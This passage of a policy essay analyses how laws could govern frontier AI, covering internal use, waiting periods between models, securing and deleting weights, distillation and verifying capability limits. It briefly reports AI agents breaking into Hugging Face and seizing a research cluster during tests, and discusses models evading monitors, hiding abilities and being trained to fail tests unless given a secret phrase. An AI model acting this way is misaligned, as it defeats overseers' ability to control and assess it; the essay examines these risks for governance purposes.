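The company might have a stronger argument under the exemptions for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". If the company never sells the model, that exclusion could last for the model's whole life, unless internal use counts as placing it on the market. The exemption can't settle whether it does.

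Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats controlled experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, but work on scaling up production as product development. By analogy, training a small model to deceive people so that researchers can study deception would be scientific research. Writing code to train a commercial successor would be product development, which the Act exempts only until the company puts the system into service.

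Pistillo also points out that excluding internal general-purpose models would have an odd result, because the Act could then cover a company's internal use of a modest, specialised system but not of its most capable model. On balance, the Act probably covers the invented model, but Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries as untested.

The company might be able to avoid the Act by moving the work out of the Union. If it withdrew the assistant from Dublin but sent the resulting research there, it could still be covered, because the Act applies to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the Union. If it kept both the model and the output outside the Union, the Act would have little basis to apply until the company began selling the successor there.

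The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds duties that apply before release. Signatories must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research as one source. They may continue to develop or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This amounts to a limit on internal use, but each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

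The code also requires a detailed Model Report, in which the company must describe how it has used the model to develop other models. Kwon and Casper note that this report is due only when a company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, they expect regulators to see mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes, plus reports of any serious incidents. But if Pistillo is right that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the company would have to provide the full report for an internal model too.

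Even if the Act applies, the Commission's control over the EU market is of little use against a model that isn't for sale. An order restricting the model might cover engineers in Dublin, but probably not those in San Francisco. The threat of a fine is probably more useful, as long as the company wants to do business in the EU.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, explicitly cover internal use. Both require large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company and send the state a confidential summary of them every three months.

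Neither statute defines "extensively". Daily use by several hundred engineers would surely count, while a month's trial by 20 of them might not. Either way, the invented company would have to include the risks of using the model internally in its quarterly summaries. But the states would receive only the company's own conclusions, without the test data behind them or an independent way to check them.

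The two laws differ more on incident reporting and on identifying the companies concerned. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also protects employees who report dangers, a protection Kwon and Casper find missing from New York's law. New York requires large developers to register every two years, so its officials know which companies to ask. Its law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

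The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give officials much deeper access. The Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. It would also test models for scheming and loss of control, which are serious concerns when a model has wide access inside a company. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban on deploying a noncompliant model would not stop the invented company from giving its engineers access.

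The department also couldn't request material on a model it didn't know about. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break its duty to take part for years without anyone noticing, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

Two newer federal bills also deal with internal use, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would require developers to explain how they review risks before deploying a model internally, to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. These duties closely resemble those in the state laws, but the bill's emergency power to suspend or restrict development goes much further.

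The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require reports on internal models, including any that have shown "when unprompted" that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This description closely matches the invented model, but read literally, it might exclude a model that speeds up research only when engineers tell it to.

| Law or bill | Does it cover the invented model? | What must the company disclose? | Can an official forbid the internal use? |
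|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if people in the EU use the model or its output | If it signs the code, its safety framework and serious incidents; also a full Model Report if internal use counts as placing the model on the market | Uncertain, and at most within the EU; a fine is more likely |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, though the duty to review risks first depends on "extensive" use | A public framework, quarterly confidential summaries and critical incidents | No |
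| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if the company develops or operates it partly in New York | Much the same as in California, plus registration | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Arguably | Code, training data and weights, if the department asks | No, only release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | A public framework, regular confidential summaries and critical incidents | Possibly, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |

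American law as enacted can require a developer to disclose some information about its model, but it gives officials no power to stop the developer's engineers from using the model.

### Models that change between assessments

Even a good disclosure goes out of date. Suppose the invented company assesses its model in January and decides that any improvement of less than 5% on its coding tests is immaterial. Further training and new tools then raise the model's score by 3% a week. No single week's change would be material, but after 13 weeks the score would be 47% higher.

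Under the California and New York laws, the developer decides which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures. The next quarterly summary should mention an improvement to the model, but by then the model's successor could have been relying for weeks on code the improved model wrote.

The EU's code handles this better. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its earlier safety justification has been "materially undermined", and the code lists new tools and more inference compute as possible reasons. On a fair reading, the company must compare today's model with the one it last assessed rather than last week's. The states could require the same comparison. That would catch the gradual 47% improvement without extra quarterly paperwork, though the company would still judge whether the change was material.

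A developer may also turn one assessed model into a dozen internal variants, each with different training and permissions, and it isn't obvious which of them the original assessment still describes.

### Where testing ends and use begins

A law that applies to internal use has to say when use begins. This is difficult because companies often move from testing to use gradually. Anthropic wrote that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and that more and more staff began using them. The period before release can also be long. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it.

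One reasonable test is what happens to the model's output. Engineers who score code the model wrote and then delete it are testing the model, but if they add the code to the successor's training software, they are using the model, even if they also record how well it did. Kwon and Casper suggest similar criteria, such as whether the organisation relies on a system's work, whether the system can access sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria match the danger well, but a regulator would depend on the company to report them honestly.

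Kwon and Casper instead suggest a mechanical threshold, such as one where duties begin once a company has used a set amount of total inference compute on a model. If the threshold were 10²³ FLOP, a model with 100 billion parameters, which needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, would reach it after producing 500 billion tokens. A thousand agents, each producing 50 tokens a second, would take almost four months to produce that many. Thirty thousand agents, about as many as Anthropic had on its main internal platform in August, would take four days.

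Such a rule would allow small trials and catch wide use quickly. It would also be easier to verify than a company's account of what it relies on. But it wouldn't track risk very closely. A large, harmless set of tests could exceed the threshold, while a single agent controlling a training cluster could do a lot of damage long before reaching it.

Requirements to contain and monitor a model shouldn't depend on this distinction. They need to start when the developer first runs the model, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The distinction matters more for deciding when a model may begin to shape its successor.

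### Widening the definition, or requiring a licence

The simplest way to cover internal use is to define deployment to include it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would need only a few words changed. Its existing ban would then stop the invented company from letting its engineers rely on the model until the company complied. Kwon and Casper argue that a comparable system should trigger the same safety and security requirements whether a company uses it or sells it. They also recognise that a broad definition could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

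Officials would have to enforce the law against activity that outsiders can't see. Kwon and Casper list fines scaled to a company's revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal systems, and a ban on releasing products until the company's internal use complies. The ban on releases is promising because officials can easily check whether a company is obeying it, and most developers need the revenue. It would do little against a company that could afford to stop selling for a while, and officials would first have to discover the violation, most likely through a whistleblower.

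A licence would go further by forbidding internal use until a regulator approved it. American drug companies already have to submit detailed trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. A licence for the invented model could list what the model may do, such as writing code that a person reviews, but not starting training runs. The company would have to apply again to give the model more freedom. Tying approval to permissions would also address some of the gradual change that periodic assessments miss.

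Licensing has considerable drawbacks. The regulator would need staff who could judge a new model about as well as the people who built it, and with too little expertise it might approve everything. Slow decisions would delay harmless work. Licensing also doesn't reveal unlicensed use, so the regulator would have to rely on inspections or informants to find it.

Amodei's proposed law would let a company use a model internally without first getting its risk assessment approved, so it stops short of a licence. According to Mynavi News, the authorities could halt internal training or use through a defined procedure if a model posed an unacceptable risk to society. This is much easier to administer than approving every use, but engineers could keep training or using the model until the authorities learned of the risk and acted.

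### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would make the authorities less dependent on what a company chooses to report. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes Amodei's September proposal to give outside experts employee-level access to a laboratory's systems, and Altman's promise to do the same at OpenAI. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, recommended similar steps across the industry.

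An evaluator at the hypothetical company could see that the model was writing its successor's code, notice when the model received new permissions, and compare versions from week to week. These observations would be far more informative than a quarterly summary.

Mowshowitz calls the promise an excellent commitment. He thinks the companies have fallen short of it because even well-meaning ones have intellectual property to protect, which makes access expensive and annoying to provide. Amodei's law would require companies to admit evaluators, so they could no longer withdraw when the arrangement became inconvenient. The law would still need to specify what companies may withhold.

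Evaluators also can't stop a company from using a model internally. If they find that the model is evading its monitors, they can tell the company or, where their agreement allows it, the public. A law could require them to report serious findings confidentially to the authority with power to halt internal use. That would protect trade secrets better than publication, but the company's staff might become more guarded around an evaluator who reports to the government.

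### A waiting period between models

Amodei's most specific limit on internal use would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to improve the next generation, if that model were significantly more capable than earlier ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow, and to give researchers time to study each new model before it influences another.

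Anthropic is testing a much shorter delay. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make the next one more capable. It may use the model for security and safety research during that time, once it has confirmed the model is safe to use internally. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the period over time, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. The company has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

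The effect of a waiting period depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose each model helps to build the next, and the company needs a fixed time to finish the successor once the current model is allowed to help. The table shows the greatest number of generations that could follow one another in a year:

| Time to build the successor after the wait | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
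|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

If building a model takes four months, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period makes little difference. If AI shortened the work to a week, it would cut the maximum number of generations by two-thirds, and a 90-day wait would cut it by more than nine-tenths. A waiting period is therefore mild now but would become much stricter if development sped up, which is when people would most want one. It doesn't limit how much better each generation is, and people and older models can keep working during the wait.

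The exemption for safety and security research is sensible, since a company would want its best model to look for flaws in its own defences. But the same work can improve both safety and capability. If a new model repairs a training environment in which earlier models cheated, its successor will probably be more honest and better at its tasks. In Anthropic's trial, the company decides whether that counts as safety research. A law would need to have someone else decide, or at least require a record that an evaluator could review.

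Companies could also get around the rule for when the waiting period starts. Anthropic's 14 days begin when training ends, but snapshots of Opus 4.6 were in internal use before then. A developer could use a late checkpoint for most of the work on the successor, then observe the full waiting period with the finished model. It could also use the new model's outputs to train an older model that it was allowed to use immediately, or release a series of small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

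To close these gaps, a law would have to apply the wait to checkpoints and to models trained on the new model's outputs, and measure improvement against the last model that had completed a wait. Inspectors could look for violations in the company's records of which model wrote which code. Evaluators already working at the company would be well placed to check those records.

A company that waits alone also gives its rivals an advantage, since they can still use their own new models immediately. This may partly explain why Anthropic's trial is so much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

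### A threshold for automated research

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, propose a different trigger. They would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. The company could use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI faster.

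They aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they focus on preparations that would be worthwhile even if automated research never became dangerous. They want companies to share more about how well AI can automate particular research tasks and how much of their own research it now does. They would leave most of this disclosure voluntary and reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection.

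This approach has some advantages over a waiting period. It would not restrict a company whose new model did little to speed up research, however capable the model was in other ways. It could also last as long as the danger did, whereas a company that had waited 90 days could then use its model without limit. Fist and colleagues also want to avoid putting more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage, as a wait would if only one company observed it.

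But the threshold requires a measure of how far a company has automated its research, and the best data are inside the company. Anthropic's index, for instance, depends on Anthropic's ratings of its own work. If a high rating meant giving up the most productive research, a company would have a strong reason to rate its models' contribution lower. Incentives are also weaker than a prohibition. If each new model made the next one much easier to build, a company might keep going even if that meant turning down a very generous subsidy.

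A waiting period would be easy to apply to the hypothetical company, because the records would show when it finished training the model and when the model first wrote code for its successor. To apply the research threshold, an official would also have to estimate how much slower the work would have gone without the model. METR could give only a wide range for that kind of estimate, even with access to Anthropic's data and staff.

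## What a limit can do about dangerous weights that already exist

A regulator may learn of a dangerous ability only when the model is finished. Suppose testers conclude that the invented San Francisco company's model can carry out cyberattacks that the law's capability limit forbids. The regulator could order the company to delete the weights, store them securely, use the model only for approved purposes, or train it further to remove the ability.

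### Deleting the weights

A limit could require a company to delete dangerous weights so that nobody can steal or misuse them. But a company usually has many versions of a model, and the order would have to cover all of them, including backups, late checkpoints that are nearly as capable, compressed copies that cost less to run, and smaller models distilled from the original.

An inspector could check that the files the company declared matched the model the testers examined, then watch the company erase them all. This would show that those files were gone, but not that the company had declared every copy. To look for other copies, the inspector would have to rely on transfer records, staff interviews and signs of unexplained chip use.

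The company might also be able to rebuild the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that reproducing a model's weights requires the computing power, training data and algorithms that went into them. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The developer already has the data, code and staff, so it would mainly have to pay for the computation again. Better algorithms would also make the second run cheaper. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, a $100 million run would cost about $11 million two years later, if chip prices stayed the same.

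The regulator could order the company to delete its code and data too, but the know-how would survive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), finds that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories. Someone can pass on parts of it in a brief conversation.

Deletion therefore needs to come with a ban on repeating the run, which is a limit on training. This ban would be easier to justify than one based on a forecast, because the regulator already knows from the first run what the method produces. The hard part would be deciding how different a new run must be to fall outside the ban. The regulator would also need a way to detect a new run, and a compute threshold would help.

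### Storing them securely

Storing the model instead of deleting it makes sense if the test might be wrong, or if the company might later develop good enough safeguards to use the model. Researchers could also study a stored model under supervision.

RAND considers weights easier to protect than a model's architecture (its structure before training) or its training data. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and much of the data comes from public sources. Weights can take up terabytes, and most of a model's users never need to read the whole file. If a company limited outgoing traffic from its storage system to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte file over that connection.

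Commercial models are hard to isolate because customers expect them to be online all the time. If nobody may use a model, the company can keep it offline. A ban on use can therefore make the weights safer, as long as the company does keep them offline.

An outsider could check stored weights fairly well by sealing the equipment, or by splitting the decryption keys so that the company and the regulator must both agree to open the files. Undeclared copies would be as hard to find as they would be if the weights had been deleted. The company also wouldn't need to rebuild anything if it broke the rules or a later government changed them.

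### Allowing restricted use

A regulator could let the company run the model only for a short list of users and purposes, such as helping hospitals and software makers repair flaws before attackers find them. Inspectors could compare the company's logs with that list. Use by outside customers would be easier to check than use by the company's own staff, because customers have their own records.

The drawback is that the model has to stay online. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic, the company judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the public in April 2026, and an unauthorised group gained access to it on the day of the announcement. This is less serious than theft of the weights, because the company can cut off access. But an intruder can use the model until then, and an approved user can save its answers and train another model on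 them.

### Training the ability away

Removing the dangerous ability would be the best outcome if it worked, since the company could still sell the model's other abilities. How well it can work depends on how separate the ability is from the rest of what the model knows. Facts about growing a particular virus are fairly separate, but hacking relies on ordinary programming skill, so training that removed it would probably make the model a worse programmer.

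It is also hard to tell whether the ability is gone or the model has only learned not to show it. Outside testers could try to restore it with a little further training, then compare the result with a similar model that never had the ability. If the comparison model needed 10,000 training examples to learn the attacks and the treated model needed only 200, most of the ability was probably still there. If the testers failed to restore it, that would be weaker evidence that it was gone, because someone else might have a better method.

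The company would also have to delete or lock away the weights from before the treatment, since it could otherwise get the ability back by loading them. Removing the ability reduces the danger only of the version people use.

### Why theft defeats a ban on deployment

A ban on deployment binds the company that built the model, but it won't stop a thief who has already broken the law by taking the weights.

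Thieves also avoid almost all the cost of training. According to RAND, they need only the architecture, which they might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND cites a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a billion tokens would have cost less than $5,000. They can also run the model without restrictions or monitoring. A ban on sales could make theft more attractive, because a criminal group or a foreign agency could no longer buy access.

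RAND's framework matches five levels of security to five classes of attacker:

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions |
| 5 | Those institutions' highest-priority operations |

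RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack. The experts estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. RAND's scores are rough averages of their opinions, and the experts disagreed significantly on some issues.

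RAND concluded that if AI advances rapidly, adequate security will require much more investment than companies seemed likely to make. Some useful steps are much less demanding. A RAND newsletter recommends giving fewer people access to the weights, setting up programmes to detect insider threats, and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks.

### Where the laboratories stand

Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company had reached level three. The public evidence since then is patchy. In March 2025 Anthropic said it would add security protections before releasing a model that could help a state programme with moderate resources develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. In July 2026 RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels, but it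 was discussing how to protect know-how rather than weights.

There is less reason to think that any company could stop a determined state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for level five but is only a first version. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained full control of one of its research clusters, which suggests a skilled human intruder might have been able to do the same.

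Anthropic recently postponed pre-training of its next frontier model to improve its safeguards around weights and its work on alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the number was representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is unusually careless.

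Anthropic gave investors a similar reason in its IPO filing, saying it had delayed the run to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing names governments and company insiders as possible threats, including people who might get a job at Anthropic under a false identity.

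Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can verify the delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the old and new dates and decides for itself when the security is good enough. But Tech Trenches accepts that there probably was some delay, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

### Claims that states have already stolen weights

In November 2026 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, said it "seems entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. He offered no evidence.

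RAND says that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024, neither of which describes theft by a government. In September 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers with a range of motives were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. This shows that hackers are interested in stealing weights, but not that a state has succeeded.

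Amodei said Anthropic's delay did not follow any security incident, or even a credible concern that one had occurred. This is mild evidence against a known theft at Anthropic, but little evidence against an undetected one, and a competent intelligence agency would try hard to avoid detection. A government doesn't need proof of past theft to require better security, but it shouldn't treat Wiblin's suspicion as fact when it estimates what its rivals have.

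### When the developer publishes the weights

After a company publishes a model's weights, a regulator can order websites to remove them and cloud companies not to host them, but people who have downloaded the files can keep using and sharing them. RAND says securing particular copies has no value once a model is public.

Publication also makes a test result less useful. A model might be safely below the limit on the day of its release, then exceed it a year later because someone has invented a better tool or training technique. The regulator can respond to the new result if the model runs on the company's servers, but a decision to publish the weights has to allow for every later improvement.

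In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz argues that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks if it also lets anyone publish any model, whatever the government decides. A capability limit that exempts open models would not cover the models for which mistakes are hardest to correct.

### How long one locked-up model contains an ability

Even perfect security for one company's model doesn't prevent other companies from building something similar. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Amodei puts it at six to 12 months, though he was comparing Chinese models with American ones.

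Suppose that on 1 January a company's model becomes the first that can carry out a certain attack, and a regulator has it locked away the same day. A comparable open model would appear around the beginning of May by Epoch AI's estimate, or between May and August by the AI Security Institute's. Testing would use up part of this period. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that Astra had Critical cyber capability, which is about a fifth of the four months from January to May.

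Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to an October post by Amodei that Tech Trenches describes. That is about as long as the lag Epoch AI estimates. Defenders could use those months to prepare, but if the regulator had ordered the company to delete the model, they would have had to prepare without using it.

These estimates are averages over many abilities, so an open model might take much longer to match the leading models at a rare skill, or might acquire it first. They also come from a period when the leading companies were selling their best models, which let competitors learn from the models' answers. Competitors might fall further behind if the leaders stopped selling those models.

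### Copying an ability without the weights

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so a developer can use it to transfer some of the model's ability without seeing its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use. Xakep's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had identified seven Chinese laboratories and attributed over 151 million requests between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the total it had alleged for all three companies in February.

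Some of the traffic would have been very hard to distinguish from normal use because it consisted of real customers' questions. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers for training. The customers thought they were talking to Kimi or DeepSeek. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought saved conversations with Claude from outside suppliers.

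On 8 September 2026, American security agencies made similar accusations against six companies and said the Chinese government probably knew (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusations as an attack on China's AI industry. Both the agencies and Anthropic have an interest in the matter, but Anthropic at least gives specific request counts.

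It is much less clear how much ability the copying transferred. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial" but said the company couldn't quantify them precisely. A White House memo from April said that distilled models match American ones on "select benchmarks", according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. A distilled model that does well on a few benchmarks may still be much weaker at long, difficult tasks. Dangerous abilities may also transfer without the safeguards, which Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep.

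A limit on release protects fairly well against distillation, because a laboratory can't query a model it has no access to. But the limit has to apply before the model goes on sale. If a regulator orders a company to withdraw or delete a model after three months on sale, other people still have the saved answers and can train new models on them. Some protection is possible while the model is on sale. The American agencies advised companies to alter the answers they give suspected distillers and to share information about distillation campaigns.

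### Requiring security before training

Supporters of capability limits can reply that the law could demand protection against theft before a model is tested. It could require security in proportion to the capabilities the developer expects, and forbid the training run until that security is in place. Amodei's proposed law would make companies assess their security risks before training starts. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to fix the problem before they train more powerful models.

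For example, a law might require level-four security for any model that the developer expects to give serious help with cyberattacks. A company at level three would have to improve its security before training such a model. This rule limits training based on forecast capability, but it doesn't cap how capable the model may become.

Forecasts of particular abilities are often poor, but that matters less for a security requirement than for a ban. If a regulator overestimates a model's abilities, the company pays for security it didn't need and starts later. If the regulator underestimates them, a thief may get a dangerous model that nobody can recover, so it is reasonable to require more security than the forecast calls for. A ban with the same margin for error would stop harmless models altogether.

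This advantage shrinks at the highest security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting know-how from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need government support. A law that demanded level-five security immediately would probably halt frontier training until the preparations were finished. Supporters of a halt might welcome that, but a legislature should understand this effect before passing such a law.

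Because security takes so long to build, forecasts for individual runs would often come too late. A government could instead publish a schedule based on the general trend in capabilities, with each level of security due well before the models that need it are expected. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the defence department, intelligence agencies and others agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. A RAND study of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care finds that a regime also needs a capable institution to run it, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Anthropic set the standard behind its own delay, and no outside institution ran it, verified compliance or enforced it.

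A security duty would make theft less likely, but it would not stop the developer from misusing the model or publishing it. If the developer plans to publish the weights, strong security during training protects them only until release. The law would have to settle whether the developer may publish the weights and how securely it must keep them until then.

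## Whether a limit still holds once the money is spent

A government is best placed to stop a model before training begins. Inspectors can count the chips and measure the power that the run needs, and a developer that is refused loses only its plans. After the run, the government has to judge a model that it may not be able to examine properly, and then tell a company to give up something it has already paid for.

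### Counting chips and testing models

A developer that wanted to hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and finish it in 100 days would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as more than 30,000 American homes, and a power company would notice. A government can also refuse the chips or the grid connection without knowing anything about the model. Export controls work this way, and Amodei wants to keep them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying that domestic rules should go with controls on chips and chip-making equipment and blocks on China's remote use of data centres.

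In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs are general-purpose, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. From outside, a data centre that is training a model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. An inspector who counts the chips can work out the most training that could have happened there, but not how much did. That maximum is still useful for enforcing a compute cap, because it rules out sites too small to break the cap on their own.

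Capability limits are much harder to verify between rival states. If the United States and China agreed not to train any model that could break into a well-protected power grid without human help, Chinese inspectors checking an American laboratory would have to be sure they were testing its best model. The laboratory could give them a cryptographic fingerprint of each set of weights, which would show that the tested model was one it had declared. But a fingerprint can't reveal a better model on an undeclared cluster, so the inspectors would still need to count chips.

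They would also have to bring out the model's full ability, which might mean training it further on hacking with its safeguards off. The Americans would then be helping a rival's engineers build a cyberweapon. If the laboratory's own staff did the training, they would have an incentive to do it badly. They could train the model to fail unless a prompt contained a secret phrase.

Finally, the two governments would have to agree on the tests. A laboratory that knew the tests in advance could prepare its model to fail them. Secret tests would avoid this, but the host couldn't tell whether they were fair, and the best ones might reveal flaws that the inspectors' own spies were using. The governments would also dispute the scoring, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. Each would probably prefer the method that favoured its own models.

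A sealed facility that released only a final score might protect some of these secrets, if both sides trusted it. The problem is smaller within one country, where a regulator can examine a model in confidence and punish a company that lies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) relies on embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their commitments, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to admit each other's staff to frontier laboratories on those terms. The difficulty of verification is therefore a better argument against an international capability limit than against a domestic one.

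### When an expected ban deters a developer

A ban on release can affect training before anyone tests a model, because developers plan for it. In an invented example, training a model costs 1 and releasing it earns 3. The developer thinks there is a probability *p* that the government will ban the model once it exists, in which case it earns nothing. Training is worthwhile if

3(1 − p) > 1

so the developer goes ahead unless it thinks a ban is more than 67% likely. The critics' timing argument leaves out this effect. A capability limit that officials can apply only to finished models may still stop a run, if the developer expects the model to cross the line and expects the officials to act.

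The developer's decision depends on how likely it thinks the model is to cross the line, and how likely it thinks the government is to enforce the ban if that happens. If it puts each probability at 80%, the chance of losing the revenue is only 64%, and it trains the model. If a banned model also brought a fine of 1, any chance of an enforced ban above 50% would deter the developer.

The threat gets weaker as the developer spends its budget, because it can't recover that money by stopping:

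| Share of the training budget already spent | Cost still to pay | A ban deters the developer only if it is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 67% |
| Half | 0.5 | 83% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.1 | 97% |

The developer also has more reason to fight a refusal later on. Before training, a refusal costs it an expected profit of 2. Afterwards it costs the full 3, and there may be hospitals, investors and government departments waiting for the model. A legislature that wants to deter a run should therefore make its rule clear, and believable, before companies commit their budgets. (Real costs are messier than this. A developer has often bought or leased its chips before it plans a particular run, so some of the money is gone from the start, but it can use those chips for other work.)

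The result changes if the developer can use a banned model internally. Suppose the ban covers only release, and the developer can still earn 1.2 from the model by using it to write code for the next one. Training then makes a profit of 0.2 even if a ban is certain, so a ban on release can't deter training, however strictly officials enforce the ban.

If the law also covers internal use, modest enforcement may restore the deterrent. The developer in this example, if certain that release would be banned, would give up the run if it saw more than a 17% chance of losing internal use as well. If internal use were worth 2.5, that threshold would be 60%. As models become more useful for AI research, a limit that covers only release will lose its deterrent effect, and one that also covers internal use will need stronger enforcement.

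The example also assumes that a developer loses nothing by not training, which is false if its rivals continue. If it would lose 0.5 in customers to them, it would be deterred from training only if the chance of a ban exceeded 83%. A rule that bound every developer would remove much of that loss.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was the first corporate framework to promise stronger safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate, and to define each of the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) before its models reached the one below.

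Anthropic changed its promise about defining levels before the promise came due. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4, the first model to which Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections. The original 2023 policy had promised capability thresholds and detailed "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 by then, but the policy in force had the thresholds without the detailed evaluations. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the 2023 version was outdated.

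Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is the same as in the example with the lost customers, since stopping alone costs a company more when a rival is close behind. But American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead would therefore seldom require anyone to stop.

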